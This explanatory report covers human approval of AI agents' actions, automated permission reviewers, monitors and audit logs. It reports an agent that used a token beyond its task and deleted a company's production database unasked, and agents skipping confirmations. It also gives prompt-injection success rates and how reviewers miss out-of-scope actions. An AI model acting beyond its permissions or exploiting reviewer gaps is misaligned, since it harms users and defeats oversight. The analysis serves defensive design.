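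Her point about incentives has weakened since she wrote. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit from British Columbia and more than thirty complaints from people who were at the school. These put pressure on it to report more, while anyone it reports by mistake may never learn why the police came.

OpenAI has defended a high threshold for referring users to the police. According to Edelson, it told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. It also says it must balance safety against privacy and other civil liberties. Every referral exposes private conversations to the police, and in some countries a report about violence could also reveal someone's politics or sexuality to a hostile government.

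A lower threshold might also make people less willing to ask for help. A father who has frightening thoughts about hurting his son might tell a chatbot before he tells a doctor. If he believes this will bring the police, he may tell nobody. Dangerous users may also keep quiet, which would leave the monitor with less to detect. The size of this effect is unknown and hard to measure, since people who decide not to write leave no record.

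To illustrate the trade-off, suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Users referred to the police | 200 | 5,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 4 | 9 |
| Other people among them | 196 | 4,991 |

With the lower threshold, the provider would report five more attackers to the police, along with about 960 other people for each of them. If a check takes five hours, the extra 4,800 checks would occupy about 13 full-time officers. Many people would think this worthwhile if the police stopped half of the five attackers and each check was a calm conversation at the door. But if the police treated everyone like the Brazilian farmer, the 4,795 extra people who were no danger would spend a total of about 700 years in custody. The right threshold therefore depends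 heavily on what the police do with a report, which the provider doesn't control and may not be able to predict in another country.

### What the law requires, and who should receive a report

Some laws already set a lower threshold than OpenAI's. China's Interim Measures require providers to report users' illegal activities in general. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns anything that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime need only be likely, not imminent. Anthropic accepts that the Act covers certain features of Claude.ai, but it is less clear whether Article 18 applies to an ordinary private conversation with a chatbot.

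Under the duties that Giansante and others hold up as models, companies report their suspicions to specialists rather than directly to the police. A Canadian bank reports a suspicious payment to FINTRAC, a financial intelligence agency, which analyses the report and decides what to pass to the police. Child abuse reports go through NCMEC.

Violence referrals could work in a similar way. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Altman, and they reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. Such a group could accept much weaker evidence than the police should act on. A group legally allowed to check for earlier mental health calls or gun removals might have recognised the danger in Van Rootselaar's case. It could also send a crisis worker instead of an officer. But it would see many more private conversations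 than the police do now, so it would need strict limits on how long it kept them and whom it told. Its review would also take time, so a provider that believes an attack is hours away should still call the police directly.

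## Which actions by an AI agent should wait for approval?

Some of an agent's actions have to wait for approval because an agent can delete a company's database in seconds, faster than anyone could report the user to the police. But if the agent stopped before every step, the user might as well do the work themselves, so the operator needs a rule for which steps require approval.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This seems right, because an agent that has misread its task is likely to misjudge the danger of its next step too.

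### A way to sort actions

The same guidance recommends classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, adds factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems. An operator can ask whether someone can fully undo an action, how many people or systems it reaches, what it could cost, what private data it could expose, and whether the user clearly asked for it.

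The answers lead to one of five outcomes. Harmless actions go ahead. Actions that are easy to reverse also go ahead, but the software logs them for later review. The agent has to ask the user before taking an action that is hard to undo, spends money, reaches people outside the organisation or exposes private data. A second person has to approve an action if the possible loss is larger than the user could normally authorise alone. Many companies already require two signatures on a large payment, and having software prepare the payment doesn't make it safer. The operator should forbid actions that would weaken the controls, as well as very damaging actions that nobody asked for.

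A clear request can justify a milder outcome, because a user who dictates an email and names the recipient has already approved it. But the request covers only the details the user gave. "Clean up the server" is not a clear request to delete a database, and someone who says "pay the printer" has not checked the account number on the invoice. A request should never remove the need for a second person's approval, because the request may come from an attacker.

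| Action | Can someone undo it? | What it could affect | If the user clearly asked | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project folder | Nothing to undo | One file | Allow | Allow |
| Read a file of passwords or access keys | No, but the owner can replace the keys | Every system the keys open | Ask | Forbid |
| Edit a draft | Yes, from an earlier version | One document | Allow | Log |
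| Email a customer | No | The recipient, and any private data in the text | Log | Ask |
| Pay a $400 invoice | Seldom | $400 | Ask | Ask |
| Pay a $40,000 invoice | Seldom | $40,000 | Second person | Second person |
| Delete a test database | Yes, if staff can rebuild it | A few developers | Log | Ask |
| Delete a production database | Only from a separate backup | Every customer | Second person | Forbid |
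| Switch off the log or widen the agent's own permissions | Only the setting itself | Every later action | Forbid | Forbid |

The operator also has to limit the total an agent can pay in a day. With a limit only on each payment, an agent could pay a hundred $400 invoices, $40,000 in all, without needing a second person's approval.

An agent shouldn't have to wait for approval when its mistakes are cheap to fix, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a person whose time costs $50 an hour takes 20 seconds to check a request, so each check costs about 28 cents, and the agent gets one action in 200 wrong. If a bad edit to a draft costs $5 to repair, checking saves at most 2.5 cents per edit, which is less than the check costs. If a wrong email to a customer costs $500, checking saves up to $2.50 per email, and it would still be worthwhile if the person caught only half of the mistakes.

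IMDA describes a similar system at Dayos, a company that sells automation software. Dayos uses an agent to handle its own IT requests, and it scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent needs confirmation only from the employee who asked, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, an engineer must approve the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

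Dayos treats the first group as fully reversible, which is doubtful for password resets. Staff can reset a password again but can't take back what an intruder has read in the meantime. An intruder posing as an employee would also confirm the reset, so the scheme is safe only if Dayos checks the employee's identity in some other way.

### How a second confirmation should work

Suppose an agent at a small firm reads an emailed invoice from a printing company and prepares to pay $4,200. The agent should be able to propose the payment but not make it. Separate payment software should hold the bank credentials and wait for approval. IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls like this where possible, because an agent may "forget" an instruction in its prompt, or an attacker may get around it.

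The payment software then stores the exact amount, account number and date where the agent can't change them. Otherwise a hijacked agent could get approval for one payment and send another.

Next, the software shows the approver the action's real effect in plain words. It should work from the stored parameters and the firm's own records, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. If the email came from a fraudster, "Pay $4,200 to the printer" wouldn't alert the approver, but "Pay $4,200 to an account this firm has never paid before" would give her a reason to phone the printer.

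Her approval should cover only this payment and expire after, say, ten minutes. The Australian guidance recommends just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, and the software could enforce the limit with a credential that works only for this payment. If the facts change before the action happens, the software should ask for approval again. For example, approval to delete a folder shouldn't cover files a colleague adds a minute later.

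If nobody answers a request for approval, the payment should not go through. An attacker could exploit a rule that lets the agent continue after an hour's silence by acting at night, when nobody is likely to respond. To reduce the delay, the agent can work on something else while it waits. The software should record the request and the answer.

OpenAI (2026) describes a looser version in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, an account of how its staff use the coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. To act outside the sandbox, Codex needs approval unless a rule already allows or blocks the action. One rule lets it view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. It can visit approved websites, can't visit blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can set limits that users can't override,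 and an automated reviewer answers some requests in the user's place.

A Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Session-wide approval avoids many interruptions, but it covers actions the user hasn't seen. It seems reasonable for running tests but much too broad for deleting data.

### When the user is the attacker

Asking users to confirm an action protects them from the agent's mistakes. If a user asked for a cheap flight and the agent is about to buy a $3,000 ticket, the user will probably say no. Confirmation can also stop an agent that has been hijacked.

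A man using a coding assistant to break into a stranger's server would approve the login himself, and the approval in the log would make the break-in look authorised. A thief using a stolen account would also approve the agent's requests, unless they went somewhere he couldn't reach, such as the owner's phone.

These cases need approval from a second person with a separate login, and the operator has to make sure that login doesn't also belong to the requester. The approver also has to know enough to judge the request. A colleague who has never seen the testing contract can't tell whether it covers the server.

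Someone using a chatbot at home usually has no colleague who can approve an action, so the deployer or the provider has to do it instead. A deployer can list the systems the customer may test, and a provider can block the most dangerous actions for anyone it hasn't verified.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) makes the same division. It lists user confirmations among the safeguards against prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes, but not against users who ask for something harmful. For those users, it lists refusal training and watch mode. Watch mode switches on when the agent is using a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, and pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This is a sensible way to make an honest user supervise. It probably does little against a criminal, who can stay and watch, although it makes running many agents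 at once harder.

### How often ChatGPT agent asked

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025, to ask before completing actions that affect the outside world, such as buying something or sending an email. It then measured confirmation recall, the share of these actions for which the agent asked first.

| Type of action | Share confirmed first |
|---|---|
| All relevant actions | 91.0% |
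| Changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100.0% |
| Sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |

At 91%, an agent that takes 20 relevant actions a week would fail to ask for approval about twice. OpenAI thinks this figure understates the agent's performance, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. The results for critical actions are much better, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases. An agent that fails to ask about 6% of the time could still get a perfect score on 50 cases.

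The figures also don't show how often the agent asked unnecessarily, or whether users noticed a mistake when it did ask.

In this design, the model decides when to ask, which the Australian guidance warns against. An attack that makes the agent do something wrong might also stop it from asking. In OpenAI's hardest prompt-injection test, attackers tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out, and the model alone resisted 67% of the attempts. OpenAI therefore adds monitors and limits on network access.

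Training is also a weak way to forbid an action. OpenAI prohibited ChatGPT agent from making transfers between financial accounts, but in testing the model refused only 89% of such high-stakes financial tasks. Two versions of OpenAI's earlier browsing agent had refused 92% and 98%. An operator that wants to forbid an action should withhold the tool or password the agent would need to take it.

### Pausing an agent that is already working

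OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by GPT-6 Astra reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. If the monitor detects a potentially severe problem, such as destructive changes the user didn't request, it can pause or end the conversation.

After the monitor stops a conversation, users of some products can read an explanation, review what the agent did, and decide whether to resume. The monitor stays on if they do. Some conversations can't resume, including those the monitor stops through the API. OpenAI also can't always provide a detailed explanation, because of its privacy commitments to customers with zero data retention. A user who gets no explanation has to judge from the agent's actions alone, and starting again may be safer.

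Unlike a list of actions that need approval, the monitor can catch something nobody thought to list. But it runs alongside the agent without holding each action back, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. It suits mistakes that build up over many steps, whereas an irreversible action should wait for approval.

The pause does little against a malicious user, because the user decides whether to resume. A business customer can partly address this by having OpenAI send alerts to the customer's security team, which could then investigate an employee who repeatedly resumes an agent after the monitor stops it.

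### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The company's founder, Crane, published an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Abdelwahab, an employee of its cloud host Railway, published another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

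The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token (a code that works like a password), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a single command. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the account. The volume held the live data, and Railway's system deleted it immediately, which Crane says took nine seconds.

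The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. This account is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. But written instructions clearly didn't prevent the deletion.

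Under the sorting rules above, the deletion was forbidden, since it destroyed production data and nobody had asked for it. But if the agent did treat the volume as staging, it would have misclassified the action under these rules as deleting a test database and asked for approval. Crane might then have read something like "Delete the faulty staging volume?" and clicked yes.

Railway could have looked up which environment used the volume, so a rule at the cloud host would have stopped the deletion. Under this rule, the host must not delete production data until a person has seen what will be destroyed and confirmed the deletion through a channel the agent can't use. Crane asks for almost the same thing, and suggests confirming by typing the volume's name or by answering a text message or email. The text message is the better choice, because an agent that can send a deletion command can probably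 also send a name, and it may have access to the email account.

A narrower token might also have stopped the agent. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab says users could restrict them by workspace, project or environment, but admits that the right choice wasn't obvious. Even those limits might not have been enough, because a token for managing the live service's web addresses would still need access to the production environment. Such a token should also be limited to that one kind of operation.

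Railway chose a different fix. Its website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and it now does the same for deletions sent through its API. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so with this delay in place he could have undone the deletion before most of his customers noticed. A delay is arguably better than an approval, because it still works when someone approves the wrong thing. But it doesn't help with leaked data, which nobody can take back.

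In a similar accident in October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

### What governments ask for

Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that on 11 March a vulnerability database under China's industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and that many Chinese users call "Lobster". The Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), tells users to require a second confirmation or human approval before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. It asks developers to keep a list of blocked high-risk commands. For financial trading, it recommends human review and an emergency cut-off in case the agent places orders uncontrollably.

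This list of actions is sensible and close to the table's. The advice matters more for OpenClaw than for a hosted product, because there may be no deployer, leaving the user to set up the approvals. But it lets the same user give the second confirmation, so it won't stop a malicious user.

IMDA's advice on OpenClaw also includes testing the approvals before relying on them, by attempting actions the system should stop.

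Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware that they may trust the system too much. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

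The article doesn't list actions that must wait for approval, and an ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside it. Its one strict approval rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, they can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from it.

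## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

An approval step prevents harm only if the person answering the request notices that something is wrong. When Anthropic tested this with its coding agent, Claude Code, about six in seven people approved a clearly dangerous command.

The experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

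The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. In auto mode, a separate model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six commands that the model allowed.

The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. People who have approved dozens of harmless requests tend to stop reading new ones, a problem known as approval fatigue.

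Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since the testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood what they were reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

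### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and announced in the same post that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, so the 89% may partly reflect a tendency to block too much.

The testers also had nothing to lose, and a developer who might delete her own company's database would probably check more carefully than someone paid to finish a session in a test environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The gap between 14% and 89% is large enough that these factors probably don't reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands, but the 14% is a poor estimate of how any particular team would do.

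Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the safety systems may have flagged them at different rates.

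The post also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99.1%.

Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Without an automated reviewer, these users' agents would realistically act with no review at all.

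### How automated reviewers decide

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), auto mode allows actions that only read or search without review. It also allows edits to files in the project folder, because developers can usually undo them with version control. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

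The reviewer works in two stages, like the monitors that check conversations. The first stage is fast and leans towards blocking, and the second uses reasoning to check the actions the first one flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

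The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removes the results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. As a result, the reviewer often can't tell what a command refers to. If the agent asks to cancel job 4819, the fact that the job belongs to a colleague may appear only in a result the reviewer never sees.

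When the automated reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, as in an automated script, it ends the run. This limits how long an agent can keep attempting blocked actions, but it also leaves the most suspicious sessions to human reviewers, who did worse in the experiment.

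OpenAI's Auto-review checks fewer actions because Codex already works inside its sandbox. A separate agent reviews only requests to act outside it. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so only three actions stop for a person, compared with all 720 under manual approval. From these figures, OpenAI estimates that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often.

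The 99.1% approval rate measures convenience more than safety. OpenAI calculated it on requests that its own users had approved, so if a tired user had approved a dangerous command without checking it, approving it again would count as a success. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, which is a better measure of safety and is close to auto mode's result in August.

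Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, Auto-review reads tool results and can look things up, but it can't change anything. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer may still refuse.

Reading tool results could make a reviewer easier to deceive. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so the models themselves stopped most of the attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without Auto-review was 19.03%, but those runs also lacked the sandbox, so the difference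 doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect.

### Why the tests disagree so much

Auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's August experiment, 17% in its March test and 81% in an independent test. What it had to recognise differed between the tests.

The August commands were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could often recognise the danger from the text alone. The March test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. "Clean up the PR", for instance, is a request to tidy a proposed code change and doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

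The independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focused on whether auto mode blocks actions the user hasn't authorised. It used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine tasks, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs or deleting old files. Each environment also contained very similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond the permitted items, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 (81%) through.

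Part of that figure comes from the exemption for file edits, which auto mode doesn't check. The test kept its records of jobs and stored objects in files inside the project folder, so when the usual command wasn't available, the agent sometimes edited the record instead. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Perhaps few real projects are set up like this, but some are, and undoing an edit later doesn't help if another system has already acted on it.

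Of the actions it checked, the reviewer blocked 27 of 91 harmful ones (30%) and 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%), so on these tasks its decisions were no better than chance.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the best explanation in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November they ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and through Qwen Code, a similar agent. The reviewers missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

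Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and gave the reviewers the same actions again. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions.

| Test | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March, auto mode | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
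| Trębacz and colleagues, April, Auto-review | Not published | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, April, auto mode | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Anthropic, August, auto mode | 1,053 | 11% | Not published |
| Yang and colleagues, November, Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| The same, with the rule stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |
| Yang and colleagues, November, Codex | 84 | 93% | 10% |
| The same, with the rule stated | 84 | 20–26% | 3% |

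The 81% still counts against the reviewer, even though nobody had stated the rules. Anthropic tells its reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the reviewer should have blocked an agent that guessed whose files to delete instead of asking.

Using a more capable model as the reviewer doesn't solve this. When Yang and colleagues substituted stronger models, Codex missed 82 of 84 actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code missed one of 24, down from ten, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. Decisions also vary between attempts. Claude Code's default reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three attempts.

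Stating the rule helped the agents even more than the reviewers. Across 384 new runs with the extra sentence, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action. But these sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a real user will sometimes forget to mention something important. Some reviewers also approve actions despite a clear rule. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible.

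None of these tests gave the ambiguous requests to people. A user might judge them better than the software does because she knows which jobs are hers, or she might see only a job number and approve it. The August experiment compared people and software on commands that suit the software, so it can't show which is better at judging what the user meant.

### How many of 1,000 dangerous commands would pass?

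At the rates in the August experiment, a person would let through 864 of 1,000 dangerous commands and auto mode would let through 110.

| Reviewer | Commands that pass, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Person, whole experiment | 864 |
| Person, early in a session | About 830 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | About 950 |
| Auto mode | 110 |
| Both must approve, if their misses are unrelated | 95 |
| Both must approve, from the overlap in the experiment | 104 |

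Multiplying the two miss rates (0.864 × 0.11) predicts that 95 in 1,000 commands would get past both. In the experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands and people caught six of those, so 110 got past both, or 104 in 1,000. Adding the person would stop about six more commands per 1,000, not the 15 that multiplication suggests.

This is because some commands are hard for both people and auto mode to catch. People caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. The error is small here because auto mode missed so few commands, but it could be much larger for ambiguous requests, where a missing fact may mislead the person and the software in the same way.

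Multiplication also assumes that the person reviews every command as carefully as they would without the software. Someone who knows that software has already approved a command may hardly look at it. In auto mode as Anthropic ships it, people don't see the commands the software approves, so all 110 would go ahead. The user normally sees only some of the commands the software blocks, and might approve a few of those too.

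### Fewer and clearer requests

Browser users paid more attention to warnings than Anthropic's testers did. *Alice in Warningland*, a field study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, according to WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013). The researchers suggested that Chrome might be showing so many unnecessary warnings that people had grown tired of them.

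Unlike a malware warning, which appears because software has found something suspicious, a permission prompt usually appears because the action belongs to a broad category, such as shell commands, that is nearly always harmless. It therefore makes sense to let a sandbox or an automated reviewer handle the routine cases. In OpenAI's illustration, a person who spent 20 seconds on each of 720 requests would need four hours. If only three requests were left after the routine ones were handled, she could spend ten minutes on each and finish in half an hour.

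People pay less attention to approval requests that look the same every time. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw permission warnings. The share who heeded the warnings fell substantially, but when the warnings changed in appearance, it fell much more slowly and stayed high. *The Fog of Warnings* describes how people who have grown used to ordinary notifications also disregard security warnings they have never seen before. A request to delete a database should therefore look different from a request to run a test.

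*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most products show only the raw command, on a single line, when they ask for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. Users could then review requests for reversible actions quickly and spend more time on the rest.

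Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands casts doubt on this advice, but it can be right if those reviews are rare, informative and unhurried.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, perhaps because a plan describes the work in terms they can judge. It doesn't show that they notice more danger, since they may reject a plan over a design preference, such as where a button goes.

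A plan also can't cover what the agent decides later. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task when it deleted the database, so an approved plan would probably not have mentioned deleting anything. Even after the user approves a plan, software still has to check each action against the plan and stop the agent when it departs from it.

Plan approval and automated review could help each other. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers did much better once they knew what the agent was allowed to touch, and a plan is a good place to state that. The agent could propose "delete files older than 90 days, in the test folder, created by you", and the user could correct it before the work begins. The automated reviewer could then check the agent's actions against the corrected plan.

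Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. Users can interrupt a mistake that develops over several minutes, but a deletion that takes nine seconds is too fast to stop this way.

### A second person who really checks

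Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check high-risk medicines, but there is too little evidence to say that two checks prevent more errors than one. Koyama and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of 13 studies. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy.

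The second check often isn't independent. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers recorded 3,563 doses for which the rules required two nurses to check separately. They did so for 36 doses, or 1%. For 93%, one nurse told the other something that could influence her, such as the name of the drug. The error rate was almost the same with a second check (72 errors per 100 doses) as without one (71).

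Some evidence favours a second check. In a simulation with planted errors, seven of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked found the errors, compared with two of 22 in the single-check group. The samples were small, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, argues in its reply to the review, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously.

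The second approver checks an agent's payment independently if she looks up the printer's account number in the firm's records before seeing what the agent entered or what her colleague decided. If the first approver sends her a message saying "looks fine, please click yes", her approval does not count as a second check.

The second approver also needs time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague among the reasons nurses skip checks. It recommends requiring independent checks mainly in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. A company could have someone spend that long on each of a few large payments a day, but not on every command an agent runs.

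### Planting test commands

An operator that relies on human approval can measure how often reviewers catch dangerous requests by occasionally showing them one that does nothing if they approve it, as Anthropic did. Real dangerous requests are too rare to use for this. With 100 planted requests spread across a team, the operator could estimate the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

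The planted requests should include ambiguous ones, such as a harmless-looking command aimed at another team's files, because a test with only obviously dangerous requests would overstate how well people catch dangerous actions. The operator should also give the same requests to its automated reviewer to find out which ones both the reviewer and the human approvers would miss.

Planted tests may also keep reviewers alert, since they would know that a dangerous request could appear at any time. The August experiment doesn't show this, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Reviewers may start to treat every alarming request as a drill, so the software should identify each test immediately afterwards and never beforehand.

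## What should the audit log record, and for how long?

Once a dangerous action has got past every reviewer, investigators depend on the audit log to find out who or what caused it.

### What to write down

In the earlier example, a firm's agent read an emailed invoice and prepared to pay a printing company $4,200. This time, the approver phones the printer, learns that the account number is false, and rejects the payment. A useful record might look like this.

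| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Proposed at 14:02:09 UTC on 17 November 2026, rejected at 14:09:41 |
| Account and end-user code | Customer 3071, user 7f3a91 |
| Model and policy versions | Model version of 3 November, payment rules version 12 |
| Request | "Pay this month's invoices" |
| Material the agent read | Email received on 16 November, with one attachment |
| Tool call and parameters | Pay $4,200 to the account ending 8841 on 18 November |
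| Monitor score | 0.34 (the monitor pauses the agent at 0.60) |
| Intervention | Payment software held the payment because the account was new |
| What the approver saw | "Pay $4,200 to an account this firm has never paid before" |
| Approver and decision | Finance manager, using her own login, rejected it |
| Result | Payment software sent no money |

The request and the email show that the employee asked for something ordinary and that the false account number came from outside. The firm should therefore look for a fraudster rather than discipline the employee. The score shows that the monitor would have let the payment through and that the approval step stopped it. The version numbers let an investigator judge each decision by the rules in force that day.

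The log should record both the tool call and the exact text the approver saw, because the two can differ. In Anthropic's August experiment, the approval prompt displayed a dangerous command while the actual command was harmless. A log of only the actual commands would have shown 910 testers approving a harmless command, but not that they had been shown a dangerous one.

The log should take the result of each action from the software that carried it out. PocketOS's agent wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, so a log based on the agent's account could have contained the same mistake.

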